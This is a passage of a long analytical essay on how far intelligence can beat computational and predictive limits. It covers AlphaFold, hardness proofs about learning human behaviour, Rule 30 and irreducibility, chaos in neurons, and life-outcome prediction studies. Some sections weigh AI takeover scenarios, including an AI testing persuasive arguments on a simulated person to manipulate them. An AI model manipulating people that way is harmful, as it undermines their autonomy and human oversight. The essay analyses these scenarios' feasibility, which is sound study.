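At the fourteenth contest, CASP14, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 over all targets and 87 in the hardest category. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2's average score over 96 targets as 88, with a typical backbone error of about 1.5 ångströms, the length of a bond between carbon atoms. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

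The contest also shows unusually clearly how much difference a better method makes. The other teams could use the same public databases, and DeepMind said that it had trained the system for a few weeks on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors, a modest amount even then. Yet Mohammed AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* describes targets on which the next best method scored about 20, a useless prediction, while AlphaFold 2 scored almost 90. Experts had worked on the problem for decades, but their methods still had a great deal of room to improve, which they could not have learned from the hardness proofs.

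### Why natural proteins are easier

Natural selection tends to remove proteins that fold slowly or settle into several useless shapes, because they usually harm the organism. The proteins found in nature are therefore a tiny and unrepresentative sample of all possible sequences.

Physics doesn't solve the worst cases either. In Levinthal's terms, a chain can get stuck in any energy trough that is deep enough. Cells use helper molecules called chaperones to keep chains from clumping together, and destroy many of the proteins that still misfold. In prion diseases, a misfolded protein makes other copies misfold too. A protein built to encode a hard network problem would most likely tangle or clump and fail to solve it, like the soap bubbles that Aaronson considered as computers.

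More generally, a protein that folds quickly can't be as hard to predict as Levinthal's count suggests, because a computer can simulate the motion of its atoms. The work grows with the number of atoms and the folding time, regardless of how many shapes are possible. In 2011, D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, used a purpose-built supercomputer to simulate twelve small proteins folding, and the simulated proteins reached shapes close to the natural ones. With time steps of 2.5 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond takes 4 × 10¹¹ steps, and one that folds in a second takes a thousand times as many. That is far too slow for routine use, but the number of steps is still far smaller than Levinthal's 10⁴⁷ shapes.

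AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain that physical simulation had struggled with even medium-sized proteins, because it takes too much computation and models of the forces are not accurate enough. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on two other kinds of information, one of which is the sequences of related proteins in other species. Suppose two amino acids with opposite charges touch in the folded protein. If a mutation changes one of them, the protein may work badly until a second mutation changes the other to match. Over millions of years, the two positions therefore tend to change together, and a program that compares thousands of related sequences can infer that they touch, even if they are far apart along the chain.

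The other source is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures found by experiment. AlphaFold's neural network learned how patterns in sequences correspond to shapes from these structures. *Starting at Go* calls machine learning the decisive ingredient because it made much more efficient use of both kinds of data. The bare mathematical problem includes neither, since its only input is a single string whose minimum-energy shape must be found.

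*A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, a LessWrong post, disputes how much credit this success deserves. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that it was predictable, because evolution could not have found so many working proteins unless folding were fairly well behaved. The post replies that evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so its success doesn't show that folding is easy in general. It argues that biological proteins occupy a small, highly regular region of possible sequences, and that a trained network is a fast program with an enormous table of stored information about that region. It concludes that nobody has solved the actual problem.

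This is a good description of why AlphaFold works. But biologists had been trying for fifty years to work out the shapes of natural proteins, and the restriction matters little for that. The post also goes too far when it says that such a program is guaranteed to fail outside its region. If P ≠ NP, any fast method must fail on some strings in the grid model, but it may still succeed on many sequences that never evolved, and protein designers now depend on this.

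### Prediction and design in 2025 and 2026

Protein designers have an easier task in one respect, because they can choose the sequence. If a computer can't predict how one candidate will fold, they can try another. In 2003, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built Top7, a protein with a fold that nobody had seen in nature. Its experimental structure closely matched the design, although programs at the time could not reliably predict the structures of most natural proteins. Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on protein design.

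Newer design programs often use diffusion, which starts from random positions and gradually refines them into a plausible protein shape. A second program then proposes a sequence for that shape, and a structure predictor checks whether the sequence should fold as intended. Voss (2026) reports in *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* that some of the resulting proteins bind to their targets in laboratory tests. OpenFold3, an open-source system released in October 2025, predicts how proteins fit together with small molecules, antibodies, and DNA or RNA.

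DeepMind had already released more than 200 million predicted protein structures, and in May 2026 an open atlas made with another system, ESMFold2, greatly increased the total, as Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*.

CASP now includes harder problems. At the seventeenth contest, held in Rome in late 2026, teams also had to predict how several proteins join, how many copies of each are involved, and how antibodies attach to their targets. A Chinese team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) reports that the team's system gathers extra evolutionary information, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best result.

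General-purpose AI models can now predict protein structures too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) gave AI agents that write and run code a fixed amount of time to predict structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply when they couldn't. They were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* notes that such models beat the best automated methods of the early CASP contests under the same conditions. Ouyang tested whether Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 could work out a fold as a human expert would, and checked its reasoning for signs of memorised structures. He attributes the models' ability mainly to recall. AlphaFold 2 couldn't have memorised the structures it predicted in 2020, because they were still unpublished,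 but the newer tests suggest that even very capable models need a lot of stored biological knowledge for this task.

### The cost of the data and the problems that remain

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. To add one, experimenters have to produce enough of the protein, purify it, find conditions in which they can measure it and collect good data, and any of these steps can fail. The archive's managers have estimated the average cost at about $100,000 per structure, which puts the whole collection at roughly $17 billion. The sceptics' best evidence from the history of folding is that AlphaFold's designers needed these decades of other people's laboratory work. A more intelligent team in 1975 could not have trained the same system. It might have needed fewer structures or found a better way to simulate the physics, but nobody knows by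 how much.

But once the data existed, software could extend them with very little work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) reports that only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, and that many entries covered only a fragment of the protein. Experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold 2 gave confident predictions for 58%.

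Much of the rest probably has no fixed shape. Many proteins contain disordered regions, which stay flexible and may take a definite shape only when they bind to something. Other proteins have more than one shape. Lymphotactin, a human protein that helps to direct immune cells, switches between two quite different folds. AlphaFold 2 usually returns a single structure, but a useful prediction for such proteins would give a set of shapes and the time the molecule spends in each. The archive contains much less information about that.

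Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024) adds that the programs can't simulate how proteins change over time or how they behave inside cells, among thousands of other molecules. Drug designers need this information too. A drug that fits its target perfectly in a computer model may still fail because it also binds to something else or never reaches the right tissue. The folding proofs don't establish how hard these problems are. Progress may depend mostly on new measurements, as it did for structures. If so, a shortage of experiments would hold back an intelligent agent more than computational hardness would.

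### A proof that human behaviour can't be learned

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) applies complexity theory to AI itself. It claims to prove formally that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and concludes that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys".

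Their argument imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method and has ideal data. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Her task is to find a program of limited length that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than random guessing would. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of human-like ones in situation s, her program A has to satisfy

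Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n is the size of the situation's description. The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Dr Ingenia's method also doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that is not negligible.

The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem complexity theorists already consider intractable. In that problem, a solver receives example inputs labelled yes or no. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to determine which. With Dr Ingenia's method, the solver could train a program on the examples and test it on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the first case would hold, and if repeated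 attempts failed, the second would.

This step works only if the method succeeds on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. The proof therefore assumes that the data can follow any pattern a computer can generate in polynomial time, including the output of a good cipher. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this assumption as the flaw. Human behaviour is a particular, highly structured source of data. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn from human behaviour and still fail on the arbitrary data the proof requires it to handle.

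Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying the same reasoning to labelled photographs. It would then prove that no computer can learn to classify ImageNet, a collection of pictures, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above a fixed value. He compares the mistake to declaring one particular satisfiability problem intractable because satisfiability is NP-hard in general.

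The reply is convincing, and the history of folding supports it. The proofs for the grid model cover every string of beads, but evolution has produced only a small, well-behaved selection. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem likewise covers every computable pattern of data, a much wider range than human behaviour. The theorem's very low standard of success also makes it hard to reconcile with experience, since language models predict the next word a person writes far better than chance. No single system can refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but it is reasonable to ask why the difficulty hasn't appeared at the sizes people care about.

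Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, and he considers whether the argument could succeed for some part of human behaviour. People can follow complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, and a learner that sees only the encrypted messages can't predict them if the key is secret and random. But another person couldn't predict them either, so this failure wouldn't make a machine less human-like. The task may also become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. Repairing the argument would require a precise definition of "human-like" and a hard part of behaviour that matters in its own right. The repaired argument would also have to allow for learning methods whose built-in assumptions happen to suit human data, as AlphaFold's suited proteins.

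## Cellular automata: when nothing is quicker than running the process

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes are irreducible, meaning they allow no such shortcut. His main examples are cellular automata, simple systems that John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam devised in the 1940s to study self-reproduction.

### Two rules, computed by hand

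An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, with a rule that recolours the row at every step. A cell's new colour depends only on its own previous colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and the rule gives a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 elementary rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Write 1 for black and 0 for white, and XOR for "one or the other but not both". Rule 90 is

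new cell = left XOR right,

and Rule 30 is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

Starting from one black cell, the two rules give these rows:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

For example, the middle cell of row 2 is white under Rule 30 because both that cell and its left neighbour were black in row 1.

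Rule 90 has a shortcut. Its black cells mark the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle, because each number there is the sum of the two above it, and a sum of two numbers is odd when exactly one of them is odd. Row 4 is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, so only the two end cells are black. In row t, counting every second cell from the left, starting at zero, cell k is black if the binomial coefficient "t choose k" is odd. This happens when every 1 in the binary form of k has a 1 in the same place in the binary form of t.

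In binary, one million is 11110100001001000000, which contains seven 1s. Row one million therefore has 2⁷ = 128 black cells among about two million. Anyone can check a given cell by comparing two binary numbers of at most 20 digits. Running the automaton that far would take about a trillion cell updates.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 30.

### The Rule 30 prizes in 2026

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the column below the starting cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Does it ever settle into a repeating pattern? Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? Does computing its nth cell take at least about n steps of work? The column does not settle into a repeating pattern within its first billion cells, but it could still do so later. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an independent project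 working on the first question, reports on its *Rule 30* page that all three were still open in October 2026.

The last question is the most relevant to shortcuts, but a "yes" would not prove that running Rule 30 is the quickest method. Running it to row n takes about n² cell updates, so a lower limit of n steps would still allow a method a million times quicker at row one million.

Mathematicians have made some progress on the first question. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column ever becomes permanently black or white. The proof does not rule out a column that ends up alternating between black and white forever.

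*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple shortcuts. These are machines that read the binary digits of n one at a time and then give the colour of the nth cell. Such a machine needs only a few internal states for Rule 90 but would need at least 8,191 for Rule 30's centre column, though one that large might still exist.

### Wolfram's thesis

In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) treats physical processes as computations that turn a starting state into a later one. In his view, a formula can skip steps only if it uses a more sophisticated computation than the process itself. But no computation is more sophisticated than those of a universal computer, which can run any program. He concludes that if a physical system can act as a universal computer, the only general way to find its behaviour is to simulate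 or observe it.

He conceded that the known ways of building computers out of colliding balls or chemical reactions were contrived. But he proposed that irreducible behaviour is common, even in systems that are not universal computers, and that processes with shortcuts may be the exception.

Wolfram later proposed a Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated computations. In a retrospective on his 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*, he applies this to Rule 30, a hurricane and his own brain. If all three are equivalent, no brain can work out Rule 30's output faster than Rule 30 produces it.

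In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), Wolfram applied the thesis to AI and answered the title's question "inevitably and firmly no", because an AI also has to compute, and its computations are no more sophisticated than nature's. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 adjustable numbers on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton, then had it predict the second half of new runs from the first. It predicted the simple regions well but got the complicated ones only roughly right.

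The experiment provides little evidence about the limits of greater intelligence. The network was tiny by present standards, and, as Wolfram notes, an AI that could run the rule would predict everything. He also accepts that better networks might change his conclusions. Judging by an undated podcast page on Castmagic, his view seems not to have softened since. The host, Brian Keating, summarises it there as the view that even superintelligent AIs may hit hard computational limits.

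The argument from equivalence has a gap. Two computers that can run the same programs may still take very different times to reach an answer, because one uses a better method. On large numbers, a universal computer that multiplies by repeated addition can be slower than a schoolchild who knows long multiplication. Showing that a process has no shortcut therefore requires a proof about the number of steps, because equal sophistication does not imply it.

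### What mathematicians have proved

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and halts exactly when that program would run forever on its own text. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is impossible.

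This limit concerns what happens over unlimited time. Anyone can find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for a million steps. The time hierarchy theorem addresses whether there is a faster way, and its proof uses a similar trick. A program runs other programs on their own texts for a limited number of steps and gives the opposite answer. No much faster program can always give the same answers, because when run on its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer.

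For example, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) write in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that, on a standard model of a computer, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n². They conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine in general by more than a factor that grows about as fast as log² n.

This result is the strongest support for Wolfram because it doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP. It proves that some computations have no large shortcut. But it concerns methods that must work for every program, and it doesn't show that Rule 30 or a thunderstorm is one of the hard cases.

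The theorem applies more directly to Rule 110, another elementary rule. Its rows develop a regular background with small patterns that move through it and collide. Matthew Cook proved, in work published in 2004, that with the right starting row these collisions can carry out any computation. Therefore, no method can answer every question about the long-run behaviour of Rule 110.

Cook's automaton needed exponentially many steps to imitate an ordinary computer, so a forecaster could have predicted those runs very quickly by running the computer instead. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a construction whose slowdown is only polynomial. Predicting Rule 110 is therefore P-complete, meaning it is at least as hard to speed up with many processors as any other problem in P. If a large number of processors could reduce the time from t steps to a fixed power of log t, they could do the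 same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has disproved it. The result does not rule out smaller savings, such as cutting the time to √t.

Cristopher Moore extended undecidability to moving objects in 1990. He described idealised systems, including a particle moving in a three-dimensional force field, that can imitate any computer. Even someone who knows the particle's exact starting position can't always work out whether it will ever enter a given region. However, the particle's position holds the data in ever finer digits. Heat and quantum effects would scramble those digits in a real system, so Moore's result applies more to ideal mechanics than to any machine anyone could build.

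### How irreducibility differs from chaos

Unlike a weather forecaster, someone predicting Rule 30 has perfect information. They know the starting row exactly, and a computer applies the rule without rounding errors.

A system can also be chaotic and still have a shortcut, as Rule 90 does when the starting row is an arbitrary mixture of black and white. A given cell at step one million is black exactly when an odd number of 128 particular starting cells were black. Misreading just one of those cells makes the prediction wrong, but a forecaster who reads all 128 correctly can work out the answer in a moment. With Rule 30, a forecaster with perfect measurements would still have about a trillion updates to do.

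Extra effort also achieves much more against irreducibility than against chaos. With the direct method, a thousand times more computing lets an agent follow Rule 30 for about 32 times as many steps, because the work grows as the square of the number of steps. On Heninger's pinball table, a thousand times more precision adds about four bounces, and with Held and Karp's method, a thousand times more computing adds about ten cities. Computers can follow Rule 30 in polynomial time, even though "irreducible" sounds more final than "NP-hard".

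### Attempts at an exact definition

It is hard to define exactly what it means for nothing to be quicker than running a process. For any single row, a program that has the row stored can print it quickly, so a definition has to concern one program that can produce row n for every n.

Zwirn and Delahaye consider several definitions and reject most of them. Requiring a program to pass through exactly the same rows as the automaton would be too strict, because a program could avoid those rows without taking a shortcut, by computing every row with black and white swapped and correcting the colours at the end. They also consider requiring each row to contain more information than its row number, but this would admit a rule that merely adds a black cell at each end of a black strip.

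In Zwirn and Delahaye's final definition, T(n) is the time that the fastest step-by-step program takes to reach row n. A rule is irreducible if every program that can compute row n for all n also produces, along the way and in order, data from which another fixed program can quickly recover each earlier row. "Quickly" means in much less than T(n)/n steps, the average time per row. They prove that, for an irreducible rule, no program can be faster than the step-by-step one by more than a constant factor.

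They did not prove that any particular process meets this definition. Their candidates include Rule 30, Rule 110 and the powers of two written in decimal. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still lists a proof for Rule 110 as future work.

At least one of the candidates for irreducibility, repeated doubling, has a shortcut. Squaring 2 gives 4, then 16, 256 and 65,536, and twenty squarings reach 2 to the power of 1,048,576, which would take more than a million doublings. With fast multiplication, this takes far less work than listing all the smaller powers. In binary the answer is even easier, since it is a 1 followed by zeros. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites research suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how a problem is represented. As with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the lack of an obvious shortcut is weak evidence that none exists.

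### Predictable versions of complicated rules

A forecaster may not need to know every cell. In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse-grained versions of all 256 elementary rules. They grouped cells into blocks of N, gave each possible block pattern a single colour, and looked for a new rule that acted on the coloured blocks. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then colouring the blocks had to give the same result as colouring the blocks first and applying the new rule once.

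They searched in two ways. For blocks of up to four cells, they tried every way of reducing the patterns to two colours, with 65,534 possibilities for four cells. The second search kept as much detail as possible. It merged two block patterns, then merged any others necessary to keep the new rule consistent, and continued until the rule worked or every pattern had the same colour.

They found coarse versions of 240 rules. The remaining 16 were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of each that swap left and right, black and white, or both. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply, so their failure to find a coarse version of a rule doesn't show that the rule is irreducible.

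The count of 240 says little by itself, because the reductions differ greatly in how much they keep. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), describe several in detail:

| Original rule | Cells per block | What the coarse version keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 146, which looks random | 3 | Whether all three cells are black |
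| 110, a universal computer | 5 | Whether the block is 01010, which can occur only in the starting row |
| 110 | 12 | 2,965 of the 4,096 block patterns |
| 184, a model of one-lane traffic | 2 | Whether the block holds zero, one or two cars |

The coarse version of Rule 146 is Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. If the starting row is random, a given block has a one in 32,768 chance of being all black after six steps of Rule 146. Predicting that it won't be all black is nearly always right but gives almost no information. The five-cell version of Rule 110 predicts only that a pattern that can't recur will not recur.

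The twelve-cell version of Rule 110, by contrast, is as complicated as the original. It discards about 28% of the patterns, but the differences it loses don't affect the long-run behaviour. The traffic model is the most useful case, because its coarse version loses the exact position of each car but still shows where the road is empty, where traffic flows and where it is jammed.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended the search for two-colour versions to blocks of seven cells. Trying every possibility would have taken about 10²⁷ years, but they used a method like that of satisfiability solvers and finished on a laptop. They found 56 new reductions between elementary rules, but still no two-colour version of the same 16 rules. Nobody knows whether larger blocks would work for them.

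Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that almost every rule has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. The table of outcomes for large blocks is enormous, but a short rule generates all of it, so it contains many regularities. Their numerical tests on thousands of random rules support their suspicion, but they have no proof. Some of the evidence consists of block patterns that can never recur, which would give reductions as empty as the five-cell version of Rule 110.

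Physics provides better examples of useful coarse descriptions. *Prediction* (2010) notes that nobody can follow the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in an office after a few collisions. Engineers can still predict the temperature and pressure of the air well enough to design the office's heating.

### Pockets of predictability

Wolfram accepts much of this. At the end of his 1985 paper, he allowed that some questions about irreducible systems have easier answers, and in 2024 he wrote that every such system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility". He thinks science works inside these pockets, but that the system as a whole can never be reduced. He also thinks people can't always restrict themselves to convenient questions, because they face others in nature that they didn't choose.

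Rule 30 also has pockets of order. Along its right edge, white triangles appear at every second row, and their widths depend only on how many times 2 divides the row number. On the left, the pattern settles into regular stripes that cover more than a third of each row. Neither kind of order has helped anyone predict the centre column.

Wolfram is probably right that no agent will ever "solve science" completely, if that means answering every question about every process. But a superintelligence could fall far short of that and still find many more pockets of reducibility than people have, meaning cases where a shortcut predicts the result without running every step. Some processes have no such shortcuts, but neither Wolfram nor his critics have measured how many important questions depend on predicting them.

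Even if a process takes a trillion irreducible steps, a fast computer may still predict the outcome by performing them sooner than nature does. Astronomers can simulate billions of years of planetary motion because they treat each planet as a single point. Outpacing nature is harder when every atom matters, because a computer needs many atoms to represent one. Simulated proteins, for example, fold far more slowly than real ones. To run faster than a large system, a simulation therefore usually needs a coarse description of it as well as a fast computer.

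An agent can also choose or build systems it can predict. Most starting rows in Rule 110 lead to a tangle of collisions, but Cook designed rows in which each collision had the effect he wanted.

Control is even easier in Rule 30, where the centre cell's next colour is its left neighbour XOR (centre OR right). An agent that can set the left neighbour before each step can look at the other two cells and pick the colour that produces the result it wants. By repeating this, it can make the centre column spell out any message without predicting more than one step ahead.

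In automata, as in chaotic systems, an agent that can act only at the start can achieve less than one that can keep making corrections. It can still make the centre column follow any finite sequence of colours, since, as Condrey notes, there is a starting row that produces each one. Finding that row takes about as much work as running the automaton. But no starting row with a finite number of black cells can keep the column one colour forever. If the black cells all lie within w places of the centre, the column stays the same colour for at most w + 2 rows.

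### Rivals under the same limit

If a process has no shortcut, anyone who wants to know its outcome has to do the same amount of work. Being more intelligent doesn't reduce that work, but a faster computer finishes it sooner. An AI with a large data centre would get the answer before a person with a laptop, even if both used the best possible method. Irreducibility would prevent a large advantage only where speed doesn't matter or where nobody can obtain much more computing power than anyone else.

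Predicting another agent is harder, because it can react. In a simple game, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other if they differ. They can't both predict the other's choice before making their own, because one would copy the prediction and the other would do the opposite. This is the same contradiction as in Turing's proof. But if one player can run a complete copy of the other faster than the original can think, the faster player wins. The slower player's best defence is to toss a coin or keep some of its internal state secret.

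An irreducible process does not provide that secrecy by itself. Wolfram used Rule 30 to generate random numbers in his software Mathematica for many years, and in the 1980s he also proposed it as a cipher with a secret starting row. A rival who knows the starting row can run the rule too. In 1991 the cryptographers Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach showed that an attacker who sees enough of the centre column can recover the secret row much faster than by trying every possible row. The cipher was therefore insecure, even though nobody had found a quicker way to run Rule 30 forwards.

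## People, societies and politics: how far forecasting and influence can go

An AI that could run a full copy of a person could try a thousand arguments on the copy, then use whichever worked. Stories in which an AI takes power usually require only that it foresee and influence people much better than people do. The dispute about powerful AI depends more on this less extreme case than on any other, and it is also the case about which the fewest theorems have been proved.

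### Chaos in the brain

In an AI Impacts essay on chaos and AI safety, Heninger and Johnson argue that a neuron-by-neuron simulation of someone's brain would not match the original for long, because parts of the brain are chaotic. They write that even a simulation as accurate as physics allows would stop matching within about a second. A superintelligence therefore couldn't find the perfect sentence to manipulate someone by testing it on a simulation of their brain. It would also struggle to find an image or phrase that triggered one precise response. They think the limit on how well it could manipulate people may be fairly low, though they had not yet checked how well the most effective human brainwashing works.

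AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects evidence that neurons can behave chaotically. When researchers flash a light at a retina fewer than 9 times a second, its neurons respond the same way to every flash. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeats only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it becomes chaotic. In rabbits, the neurons that handle smell fire chaotically until the animal meets a smell it has learned. They then settle into a regular rhythm, apparently one of the unstable periodic orbits within the chaos, with a different orbit for each smell.

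The evidence for chaos is weaker for the brain as a whole, as AI Impacts admits. Electrodes on the scalp record millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings contain chaos or noise. The chaos is clear only during epileptic seizures, when errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

Errors can double many times before a prediction becomes useless. At the seizure rate, an emulation that began with errors of one part in a billion would stay useful for about 30 doublings, or 9 to 15 seconds. The one-second limit therefore looks too short at that rate, although errors can grow much faster in small circuits, and in one group of guinea pig neurons they doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. If the brain amplifies errors at anything like these rates, no emulation could follow a person's exact thoughts through an afternoon.

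Much of what people do is nevertheless easy to predict without simulating their neurons. A commuter who caught the 8:15 every day last month will probably catch it tomorrow. In *A week in the life of the human brain*, Wang describes recordings from inside the brains of twenty people over 3 to 12 days, while they socialised, slept and used their devices. Their brain networks formed stable states that predicted behaviour, and bursts of chaotic activity accompanied changes in what they were doing. Chaos in single neurons can also average out. In a simulation at RIKEN (2024), which neuron fired at any one moment varied irregularly, but the pattern of firing over time still carried information about an object's location.

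Heninger and Johnson accept that people are partly predictable. They compare a brain emulation to a detailed weather model, which does worse than simple averages when it forecasts too far ahead. Rules of thumb about people might likewise predict better than a simulation of every neuron. They add that even the averages could drift chaotically, but make no strong claim that this happens.

As with the weather, chaos is a much smaller obstacle to an agent that can keep correcting its course. A persuader hears a reply every few seconds and can adjust. A message can also work on most people of a certain kind even if the persuader has no perfect model of any of them.

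### Predicting the lives of 4,242 families

We need data to find out how good the rules of thumb can get. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) used a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children, visited homes and tested the children up to the age of 9. This produced 12,942 variables for 4,242 families.

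The study had also collected data at age 15 but had not yet released them, so the organisers could set a fair test, the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave research teams the age-15 results for half the families and asked them to predict the rest. The six outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit", whether the household had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the main carer had lost a job or taken part in job training. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many using machine learning.

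The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions)/(squared error of guessing the average).

Entries are scored on a scale from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is about 2.5% smaller.

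A simple formula with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, plus the outcome being predicted, or something close to it, measured when the child was 9. The teams used a wide range of methods, but even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, and combining the entries hardly improved the predictions.

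This is good evidence that cleverer analysis would have got little more out of these data, but it can't show how well an agent with other data could predict. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables but only about 2,100 families to learn from, which is very few for that many variables, and the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

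Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, followed this up by dividing the expected squared error into two parts:

expected error = variation among people with identical data + squared gap between the prediction and the true average for such people.

They call the first part irreducible error and the second learning error. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error. But the irreducible error is irreducible only for a given set of measurements, since one more question might distinguish two children who looked identical before.

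To find out where the irreducible error comes from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families. They found no short list of extra survey questions that would have improved the predictions much overall. Often the decisive event came after the last survey. One boy, Charles, did well at an online school while he worked in the family dining room. By the term the study measured, he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games, and his grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that. His mother hadn't foreseen it either, but when she noticed, she banned him from the basement and his grades recovered.

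### Poor models and plain luck

Researchers can measure the limit of prediction directly only in a world where they know everything relevant at the start. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) started with real-world data. They used 852 million Twitter posts containing links to predict how often other users would share each one. Their best model reached an R² of 0.48 on the posts with the most complete data. The poster's past success accounted for nearly all of that, and adding the post's subject made little difference.

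They then simulated a network of 7 million users in which everyone who saw a post had the same fixed chance of passing it on. They started identical posts from the same user 1,000 times to measure how much the results varied by luck alone. If all posts were equally appealing, a forecaster who knew that appeal exactly could reach an R² of 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% between posts, the limit fell to 0.60, probably because the most appealing posts sometimes spread enormously and sometimes didn't. Small errors in judging a post's appeal lowered the limit further.

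Martin and colleagues conclude that realistic limits on prediction are close to what they achieved with the Twitter data. This seems plausible for forecasters who know only the post and the network. However, in their simulation, each user's decision to pass on a post is a weighted coin toss. A company that knew its users well enough to guess who would pass on what could exceed the simulated limit, though we can't use the simulation to estimate by how much.

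### Long-range goals and Swedish test scores

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead a goal lies and the more people it involves. Past some horizon, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb, which takes only moderate skill to use. They would therefore expect an AI to have a large advantage as an engineer, whose work others can check piece by piece, and a small one as the head of a company.

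As evidence they cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, grouped by later occupation:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
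| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
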